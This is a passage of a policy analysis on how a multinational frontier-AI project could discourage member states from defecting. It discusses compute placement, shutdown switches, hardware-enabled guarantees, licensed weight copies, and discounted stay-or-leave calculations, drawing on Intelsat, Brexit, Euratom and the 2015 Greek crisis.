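Putting half of the compute abroad limits the damage but would be hard to arrange. A project with 200,000 H100s would need 100,000 of them outside the United States, which is more than the other six G7 countries had between them in October 2025. It also wouldn't much weaken a determined American government, which could add chips from its own companies to the half it seized. The foreign half would help the other founders more, because they would still have somewhere to run the model if they had stored an encrypted copy there and six of the eight released their shares of the key.

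US law would still apply to the chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close a way around existing controls. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale.

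The rule would not affect a project limited to the nine founders. But Forethought would invite China and large companies to join later, and a German data centre full of American chips could then need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese member. Washington could punish a breach with fines or by stopping further deliveries, but it could not switch off the German machines unless the chips themselves allowed it.

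### Shutdown switches as threats

Forethought includes the switches so that the other founders could stop the United States from using data centres it had seized. They would work only if a leader in Canberra or The Hague acted before the host's engineers found and disconnected them. Cutting the power would clear the readable weights from the chips' memory and leave only encrypted disks, but this would achieve nothing if the host had already copied the weights.

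In a safer design, the chips would stop unless the founders renewed their permission every day, so a host that cut the cable would get at most one more day of work from them. But a storm or cyber-attack that broke the connection would also stop the project.

If any one of the nine governments can shut the project down, their individual risks of doing so by mistake or over a quarrel add up. Suppose each government has a 2% chance in a given year of using its switch without good reason. The chance that at least one does so is about 17%. Requiring three governments to act together would reduce the chance of an unjustified shutdown to below 0.1%, but all three would then have to agree during a seizure that might be over in an hour.

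A switch also gives its holder bargaining power. Under an equal split, New Zealand would hold about 2% of the equity, yet it could threaten to shut down a model that Japanese hospitals relied on. Its own hospitals would lose the model too, which makes the threat less believable. But New Zealand could still win concessions without carrying out the threat, just as a state can by threatening to leave an organisation.

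The aftermath of the Anthropic order suggests that a switch can have influence after a single use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the government's voluntary process. Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI had accepted a limit with no legal force. It may have had other reasons, since it called the limited release the strongest path to wider availability. Still, seeing a competitor lose its best model gives a company good reason to accept a voluntary limit.

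### The know-how that staff take home

Locks and switches cannot remove what researchers have learned. Suppose a joint project discovers a training method that gets the same result with a quarter of the compute, and one member then recalls its fifty researchers and 8,000 chips. Because the researchers know the method, they can do work with those chips that would take an outsider 32,000.

In practice the member would gain less than that. Each researcher knows only part of the method, and some of the skill depends on a team that would no longer be working together. The advantage also shrinks as other laboratories find similar methods. But the remaining members couldn't easily tell how much know-how they had lost to the departing member.

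The project could limit what each person knows, as the centrifuge companies did when they supplied machines whose operators never saw the design. One team might handle data, another the model's structure and a third the software that runs the chips. If each team came from one country, no government could take home the complete method, but a government that recalled its staff could remove everyone who understood the data. The project could survive a recall if every team were mixed, but each government would then have people in every team who together might know the whole method. Sharing less between teams would slow the research in both cases.

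The lead state might not need to recall anyone. Forethought proposes contracting development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the work went to American laboratories, most of the know-how would build up in companies under American law, among staff who already lived in the United States. The United States could then leave the project with far more knowledge than New Zealand could, even if both had followed every secrecy rule.

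### Chips that enforce an agreement

Hardware-enabled guarantees would move some of the enforcement into the chips. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, each AI chip comes with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing and can block work that breaks agreed rules. If somebody tries to open the case, the device disables itself. A joint project could set its chips to block any large training run that the members had not approved.

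Governments would first have to believe that the chips had no back door. Aarne and Petrie recall old suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards. Rival countries could design the guarantee processor together and justify each choice to one another. If they trusted each other too little to do so, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, on the report's illustrative figures.

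Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand and somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 8,000 altered chips, enough to be useful for training, they would almost certainly find one. With ten, the chance falls to 1%. The method is therefore good at catching a secret training cluster but poor at catching somebody who wants to steal a model, who may need only one altered chip.

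The technology was not ready for this job in 2026. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought a basic version could spread fairly quickly using existing security parts. But they expected existing commercial designs to fall short of what rival governments would need, and considered physical protection against tampering less mature than the software. A trusted version would need an international body to set the standard, watch the factories and keep a register of chips. There appears to be no such body, and no chip that rival governments have agreed to trust. The American rule of November 2026 still depends on what a seller knows about its customer, which suggests that officials did not yet have chips that could enforce the limit themselves.

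If the chips worked as intended, they would shrink a defector's lead in training. If a member took back 10,000 chips and 8,000 of them blocked unapproved runs, it could use only the other 2,000, and a 90-day run would take 450 days. The remaining members would have about a year longer to respond. They might need less time if the defector had to buy replacement chips from companies based in their countries.

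The delay depends almost entirely on how many unguarded chips the defector has. A guarantee added to new chips would not cover the huge stock that the United States already has. Aarne and Petrie propose registering and monitoring that stock, which would matter less each year as it aged. For the first few years, guarantees would restrain the smaller members much more than the member whose defection would do the most harm. They would also do little to stop a defector from using a stolen model or a method that a researcher knows, because a defector can benefit from either with far fewer chips.

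Guaranteed chips could also be misused. If a chip runs only with a renewed licence, whoever issues the licences controls whether its owner can use it. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips. A middle power that bought such chips to escape an American kill switch would need to be very sure who held the licensing key.

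### Sharing out the model in advance

These safeguards are all meant to keep any one member from holding a complete working model. The members could instead agree from the start on what each of them will hold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs at a few heavily secured facilities. It would begin with a pilot project and grow in stages. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips, for running models as well as training them. A separate agreement would let countries import such chips only if their regulation of frontier AI had been certified.

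A partnership of this kind could train a model together and then give chips and securely held copies of the weights to licensed bodies in the member states. This would settle part of any later separation in advance, because a member that left would keep its copy and the others would keep theirs. A host that seized the main data centre would stop the next training run but would not become the only government with the current model. If America's allies had held such copies of Mythos in June 2026, they could have kept running it through the 18 days, though Anthropic might have had to stop sending updates.

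Each additional copy of the model weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. If ten licensed bodies each had a 3% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26%. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than either. Every licensed body would have to be more secure than the leading companies were then, because thieves could get the weights from whichever body was least secure.

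The choice between a split key and licensed copies depends on which danger worries the members more. A split key suits Forethought's plan, because a member that left with a full copy would break the project's monopoly. A coalition of middle powers is better suited to licensed copies, since it has no monopoly to protect and could promise a copy to persuade a nervous government to join.

A copy of the weights also loses value as newer models appear. A government that left the project with this year's weights would have a useful model for its hospitals and ministries, but it would need its own chips and researchers to build the next one.

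## Making departure cost more than staying

A member that left a joint AI project with this year's weights would not get next year's model. That loss might keep it in the project even if nothing else prevented it from leaving. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member keeps to it because leaving would make that member worse off. Most agreements between governments have to work like this, because no court or police force can reliably make a state stay.

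### The stay-or-leave calculation

Suppose a member gains S in every year it stays and would gain L a year on its own. Leaving also brings an immediate gain, G, such as a head start from stolen research, and a penalty, P. Governments value later benefits less than present ones, so for each year of delay the member multiplies a benefit by a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1. A steady yearly benefit that starts now is then worth that benefit divided by 1 − d, and the member stays if

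S / (1 − d) ≥ G + L / (1 − d) − P

If staying is worth 10 a year and d is 0.9, the benefits are 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which add up to 100. If leaving brings 60 at once and 5 a year, it is worth 60 + 50, or 110, so the other members need a penalty of at least 10. As the project nears a decisive capability, one that would let its holder dominate everyone else, the immediate gain might rise to 200. Leaving would then be worth 250, so roughly tripling the immediate gain would make the minimum penalty fifteen times as large, at 150.

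The result also depends on how patient the government is.

| Immediate gain from leaving | Penalty needed if d = 0.8 | If d = 0.9 | If d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 10 | None |
| 200 | 175 | 150 | 100 |

A prime minister who expects to lose the next election may be closer to the first column than the last. The penalty also has to be believable. If the member thinks there is only an even chance that it will be carried out, the others must double it, from 10 to 20 or from 150 to 300.

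Nobody could measure the costs of leaving and staying for a real project, but governments do compare them roughly. British ministers did so over Concorde, when their lawyers estimated that the damages for leaving would exceed the cost of staying. A member's decision depends on its own estimate, which may be wrong or may include things the other members would leave out, such as national pride.

### Why success makes leaving more tempting

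In the example, the only change between the first calculation and the second is that the project got better at its work. The members are no less honest or friendly than before. A member can sincerely promise today to share a decisive capability and still find, when the capability arrives, that it would gain by breaking the promise. This is a commitment problem, and the other members can foresee it.

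The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used the idea to explain why states go to war when both would prefer a bargain. Suppose a leader and a follower split benefits of 100 a year equally. If they separated today, each would get 45 a year. In a year the leader will be far ahead, and the follower would get only 20 a year if they separated then.

With the same discount factor of 0.9, leaving today is worth 450 to the follower. If it waits, it gets 50 this year, but from then on the leader can cut the follower's share to 20, because the follower could do no better elsewhere. Waiting is therefore worth 50 + 180, or 230. Even if the leader handed over the whole 100 this year, the follower would get only 280. So it leaves now, although equal sharing forever would have been worth 500 to each. It leaves because nothing would make the leader keep giving it 50, not because either side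 has misjudged the other.

The follower in a joint AI project could undermine it without starting a war, either by recalling its chips and researchers while the leader still needed them or by sending only its second-best people from the beginning. The project could therefore start to fail well before any member had a decisive capability to take with it.

### Promises a leading state could make

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened adversary might attack first. Partners in a joint project would instead want the lead state to promise that it will keep sharing the model and the decisions once it can manage without its partners, but the obstacles to making that promise convincing are much the same.

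Power shifts, so a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Governments also change, and the same leaders can change their minds as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest express this risk of a change in intentions as a formula. An adversary holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than c/V, where c is what it would lose by fighting now and V is what it would lose by being dominated later. For a partner, c would be the loss from leaving early. If that loss is 10 and the loss from domination is 100, a partner should stay only if it puts the chance of a hostile turn in the lead state at 10% or less. A lead state that elects a president every four years would find that standard hard to meet.

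Spending money to show goodwill does not deter a state from leaving later. If the United States spent $10 billion on a centre for foreign inspectors, the money would be gone whether or not the country kept its promise, so the spending would not affect that choice. An aggressive government would willingly spend the same amount to look harmless until it was ready to break its promise.

A public promise is a little better, since a government that breaks one damages its reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Voters might care more about a promise to Canada or Japan. Foreign disapproval would matter less to a country that no longer needed partners.

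The more promising option is a deposit that the state loses if it breaks its word. In the formal model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the deposit stops an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the government's gain from exploiting its advantage. With the figures used earlier, the deposit would have to be at least 150.

If the holder returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead. The United States would keep a large number of chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Forethought's plan to put half of a project's compute outside the United States could serve the same purpose.

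The deposit might still be too small. A hundred thousand H100s at about $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, less than half the projected price of a single leading training run in 2028. No government would give up world dominance to save $3 billion. The lead state might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the country holding them at the same time as it broke its promise.

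*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers making the promise physically impossible to break, for example with AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. A promise built into one model would also have to carry over to every successor it helped design.

Patell and Guest conclude that it is hard to demonstrate restraint to adversaries who are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which adversaries doubt both and need only enough reassurance not to attack. This hope applies only partly to a joint project. Partners would have more reason than adversaries to trust American intentions, but their own researchers would work on the project and know how close it was to a decisive advantage.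 Partners might therefore be the first foreigners who could no longer reassure themselves that the United States might not get one.

### What held Intelsat together

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan, tested such promises for nearly forty years. The United States was far ahead in the technology at the start of that period, and before the end it had helped to create Intelsat's competitors.

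The interim agreement of August 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. The most important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. According to Forethought, the European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control for the time being in return for a promise to renegotiate, expecting to be stronger by then.

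Intelsat's members disagreed from the start about whether they could build systems of their own. Schwartz (1986) records in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* that the Europeans wanted a right to do so whenever their national interest required it, while the United States insisted on a single global system. Yet the United States' own Communications Satellite Act of 1962 had reserved the right to create additional systems "if required" in the national interest. The negotiators settled the matter for five years with a preamble in favour of one system and spoken assurances that members would use only Intelsat's satellites.

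Technology soon made it easier to go alone. Before 1965, a global network might have needed twenty to fifty satellites in low orbits, with many countries sharing the cost and the scheduling. Then Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked from a fixed point above the equator. Three such satellites could cover the world, so a group of countries could afford its own regional system.

When talks on permanent terms began in 1969, the United States asked members to promise not to build or use any other satellites for international public services. France led the opposition. The result was Article XIV of the permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series. A member that wanted a separate international system for public services had to consult Intelsat first, to ensure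 it was technically compatible and to avoid "significant economic harm". Intelsat then had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

The Intelsat treaty, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and made it easy to leave. A member could withdraw on three months' notice. It lost its votes on the day the notice arrived and owed only its share of spending that Intelsat had already authorised, plus liabilities from earlier events.

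Hardly any member seems to have wanted to leave Intelsat. The Republic of China (Taiwan) withdrew in 1976, and the People's Republic joined the following year. In 1978 the newly unified, communist Vietnam announced that it would keep the membership inherited from South Vietnam, although the Soviet Union had its own system, Intersputnik. Membership grew from 14 countries in 1964 to 148 by 2001. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, no other organisation in the 1970s and early 1980s could carry international calls and television to every part of the world, which is probably why most members stayed. Members also paid the same rate for the same service however little they used it, which suited poor countries.

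Members built separate systems alongside Intelsat instead of leaving. By the mid-1980s Intelsat had cleared six of these, including ones for Europe, the Arab states and South-East Asia, finding no significant harm in each case. Schwartz notes that governments had expected these systems to stay at the edges of the network and not compete on Intelsat's main routes.

The United States then changed sides. Five companies had applied to sell satellite services across the Atlantic or to Latin America, and large American users wanted more advanced services than Intelsat offered. In November 1984, President Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". He relied on the clause Congress had written into the 1962 Act and promised to consult Intelsat, as the treaty required.

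In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, approved Intelsat's first competitors but barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, to protect what its order called Intelsat's "core" revenues (text published by JAXA). Quello (1985), one of the commissioners, feared in his concurring statement that the restrictions might not keep the new satellites out of the public network for good. Congress also wrote the limits into law, requiring a rival system to meet the conditions of 1984 and get permission from at least one foreign authority (U.S. Code, 2011, note).

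PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global satellite system, began launching in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. By 2000, Intelsat owned 19 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in fixed positions above the equator, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005). Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat to privatize. Intelsat had already decided to do so, partly because its intergovernmental committees were too slow to compete.

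The United States ended Intelsat's near-monopoly, which it had once demanded, while remaining a member and following the consultation procedure. A penalty for withdrawal would not have applied, and a penalty for breaking the treaty would have been hard to justify. A joint AI project would face the same problem if its lead state licensed private companies to train rival models under a national-security exemption like Intelsat's.

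For the United States, S fell and L rose. Winning over developing countries mattered less as the Cold War ended, equal prices made the heaviest users subsidise the lightest, and cheaper technology gave the heaviest users alternatives. Forethought can fairly point out that Intelsat did what its founders wanted for more than a decade, which might be long enough for AGI. But Intelsat's members were never competing for a capability that could decide everything at once, so its history is better evidence about slow erosion than about a sudden temptation to leave.

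### Britain, Greece and the European Union

The European Union goes much further than Intelsat in making its members depend on one another. Article 50 of its main treaty lets any member leave by giving notice, which starts a two-year period for negotiating terms. Membership then lapses with or without a deal, unless every member agrees to more time. This deadline puts most of the pressure on the departing state.

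Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, by 52% to 48%, when about 43% of its exports went to other member states. It gave notice in March 2017, needed three extensions and left in January 2020. That year Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumed that productivity would end up 4% lower than if the country had stayed. Warnings of economic loss had been central to the referendum campaign, but some voters did not believe them, and others thought control over laws and immigration was worth the loss.

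Dependence on the EU slowed Britain's exit and changed its terms, but did not prevent it. Britain left almost three years after giving notice, followed by an eleven-month transition, and accepted checks on goods moving from its own mainland to Northern Ireland.

Britain left Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, at the same time. This is the closer parallel to an AI project, because Euratom inspected British nuclear sites and legally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in them. Britain had to set up its own inspection system, sign new agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and negotiate nuclear cooperation treaties with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. It also took over the inspection equipment in Britain and agreed to pay the EU for it. The work was tedious, but civil servants finished it in time.

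Britain also hosted JET, then Europe's largest fusion experiment. European researchers kept using it until it closed at the end of 2023, so a host can leave a community without closing the community's laboratory. Britain had taken part in ITER only through Euratom, so leaving Euratom took it out of ITER too, even though Euratom itself was barred from leaving ITER. In 2023 Britain decided not to rejoin ITER.

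The euro has no treaty article that lets a member leave. Greece came close to leaving in 2015, after electing a government that had promised to end the spending cuts Greece's lenders demanded. On 28 June the European Central Bank refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A week later, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. On 13 July the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, accepted terms that were in many ways harsher, and Greece kept the euro.

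Greece stayed in the euro because its banks could not reopen without either money from the European Central Bank or a new currency, which would have taken months to introduce and would have reduced the value of people's savings. Most Greeks also wanted to keep the euro, even while they rejected the bailout terms. The lack of a treaty article on leaving the euro had little to do with the outcome, since Germany's finance ministry openly suggested that Greece take a "time-out" from the currency for at least five years.

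Greece differed from Britain mainly in how quickly the costs arrived. Greeks were queuing at cash machines within a day. Britain had its own currency and central bank, and most of the cost of leaving would come gradually, after the politicians who had chosen it were out of office. Leaders discount delayed penalties, so an immediate penalty can deter them more even if it is smaller.

The same pressure would not have kept Germany in the euro, because its banks did not need emergency loans. But in mid-2015 Germany's central bank had claims of more than €500 billion on the rest of the euro system through the payments network, and it might not have recovered all of that money if Germany had left. Those claims resembled the deposit that Patell and Guest describe, although nobody had designed them as one. No German government has tried to leave, so it is hard to say how much the claims deter it.

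### When courts and armies close the exit

Members of a federation can lose the option to leave. Eleven American states tried to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861, and the Union defeated them in a war that killed at least 620,000 people and ended in 1865. Four years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. White* that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

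The Soviet constitution of 1977 gave every republic the right to leave freely, but Moscow did not mean them to use it. After Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet government cut off the republic's oil and most of its gas, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius. Lithuania still became independent that year, because the central government was collapsing. In Canada, a milder case, the Supreme Court held in 1998 that Quebec could not leave on its own authority, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave.

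A federal government can make leaving worse for a member than staying because it has its own army, taxes and courts, which reach citizens directly. No draft for a joint AI project includes any of these, and the Western European governments that failed to merge their armies in 1954 are unlikely to do so for an AI project. If members did merge their armies, the largest would presumably supply most of the force, so the federation could stop a small member such as New Zealand from leaving, but not the United States.

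### Profits, trade and access to the model

Members of Forethought's project would share its profits in proportion to what they invested. Under an equal split, each of the eight smaller founders would have just under 1.9%. If New Zealand left but did no frontier training, it would still qualify for the 10% that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% would be split equally between countries and half by population. With 190 countries, New Zealand would get about 0.03% of the profits, roughly a sixtieth of its share as a founder.

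That would be a strong reason to stay, provided New Zealand lost its founder's share when it left. The draft treaty does not settle whether it would. An ordinary shareholder keeps its shares after resigning from the board, and if a founder could do the same, the profits would give it no reason to remain. One added sentence could make a departing founder forfeit its share. The treaty could also require part of each year's profits to be paid out several years late, so that a departing member always had something to forfeit.

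A small founding state that lost AI-related trade after resuming frontier training could be in a position close to Greece's, because Forethought would also make the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership. A government whose hospitals and tax office ran on the joint model would be in trouble within days of losing it. The threat weakens if another developer sells a model nearly as good, as Intelsat's members found once they could choose other satellites.

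A nervous government will want a promise that nobody can cut off its access, or a licensed copy of the weights in its own country. The June 2026 access order showed why. But the more secure a government's access, the less it would lose by leaving. Letting a departing member keep existing models but not receive later ones would ease this tension, because its loss would start small and grow with each release.

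### Would the same penalties bind the lead state?

Most of these penalties would have little effect on the United States. It would keep access to a model running in its own data centres, and it could use its votes to block the project from penalising it. With 52% of the equity, it would gain at most the other 48% of the profits by taking everything, which somewhat reduces the temptation to do so. A larger American share would reduce the temptation further but give the partners less reason to join. If the United States wants control rather than money, however, the limit on its extra profits would do little to deter it.

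The other founders could still act outside the project. Forethought lists threats they might use to bring the United States into such a project, including closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on it and withholding chip-making equipment. Withholding equipment is the most serious of these threats, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. Japan supplies many of the specialised chemicals. TSMC, the leading manufacturer of the chips, is in Taiwan, which Forethought leaves out of the founding group.

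An embargo would take effect slowly, because machines already in factories would keep working for a time and chips already in data centres would keep running. If it cost the United States nothing for the first two years and then 40 a year for five years, until American suppliers caught up, the total loss would be worth about 133 today at a discount factor of 0.9. That would deter a departure that needed a penalty of 10, but not one that needed 150. If the lead state expected to have a decisive capability within those first two years, it might ignore the embargo entirely.

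The embargo would also hurt the countries that imposed it. ASML would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Each founder would prefer to keep trading while the others bore the losses. The threat is believable only if the countries imposing the embargo, too, would do better by standing together than by making a separate deal with Washington.

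Forethought acknowledges that American dependence on ASML and TSMC could end if the United States built a domestic industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI. A joint project would help the United States acquire those chips, so the allies' bargaining power would be greatest before they signed and would shrink with every shipment, the opposite of what the calculation requires. The allies could slow this decline by delivering chips and machines in instalments, each conditional on good behaviour over the previous year, though the United States might refuse to build its AI programme on such terms.

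If the members cannot raise the penalty to 150, they could try to lower the gain from leaving instead. Key splitting and hardware guarantees are attempts to do that, and so is moving in smaller steps. In the example, a member that leaves loses 5 a year for ever, which is worth 50. So if leaving could never bring an immediate gain of more than 50, the project would need no penalty. The members could aim for this by waiting after each improvement until everyone had the new model before starting the next run, so that a gain of 200 would be split into four gains of 50.

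This would slow the project, so it suits a group with a comfortable lead over outsiders. It also assumes that progress comes in steps the members can see and measure beforehand. If one training run produced a jump worth 200, the member hosting it would know first.
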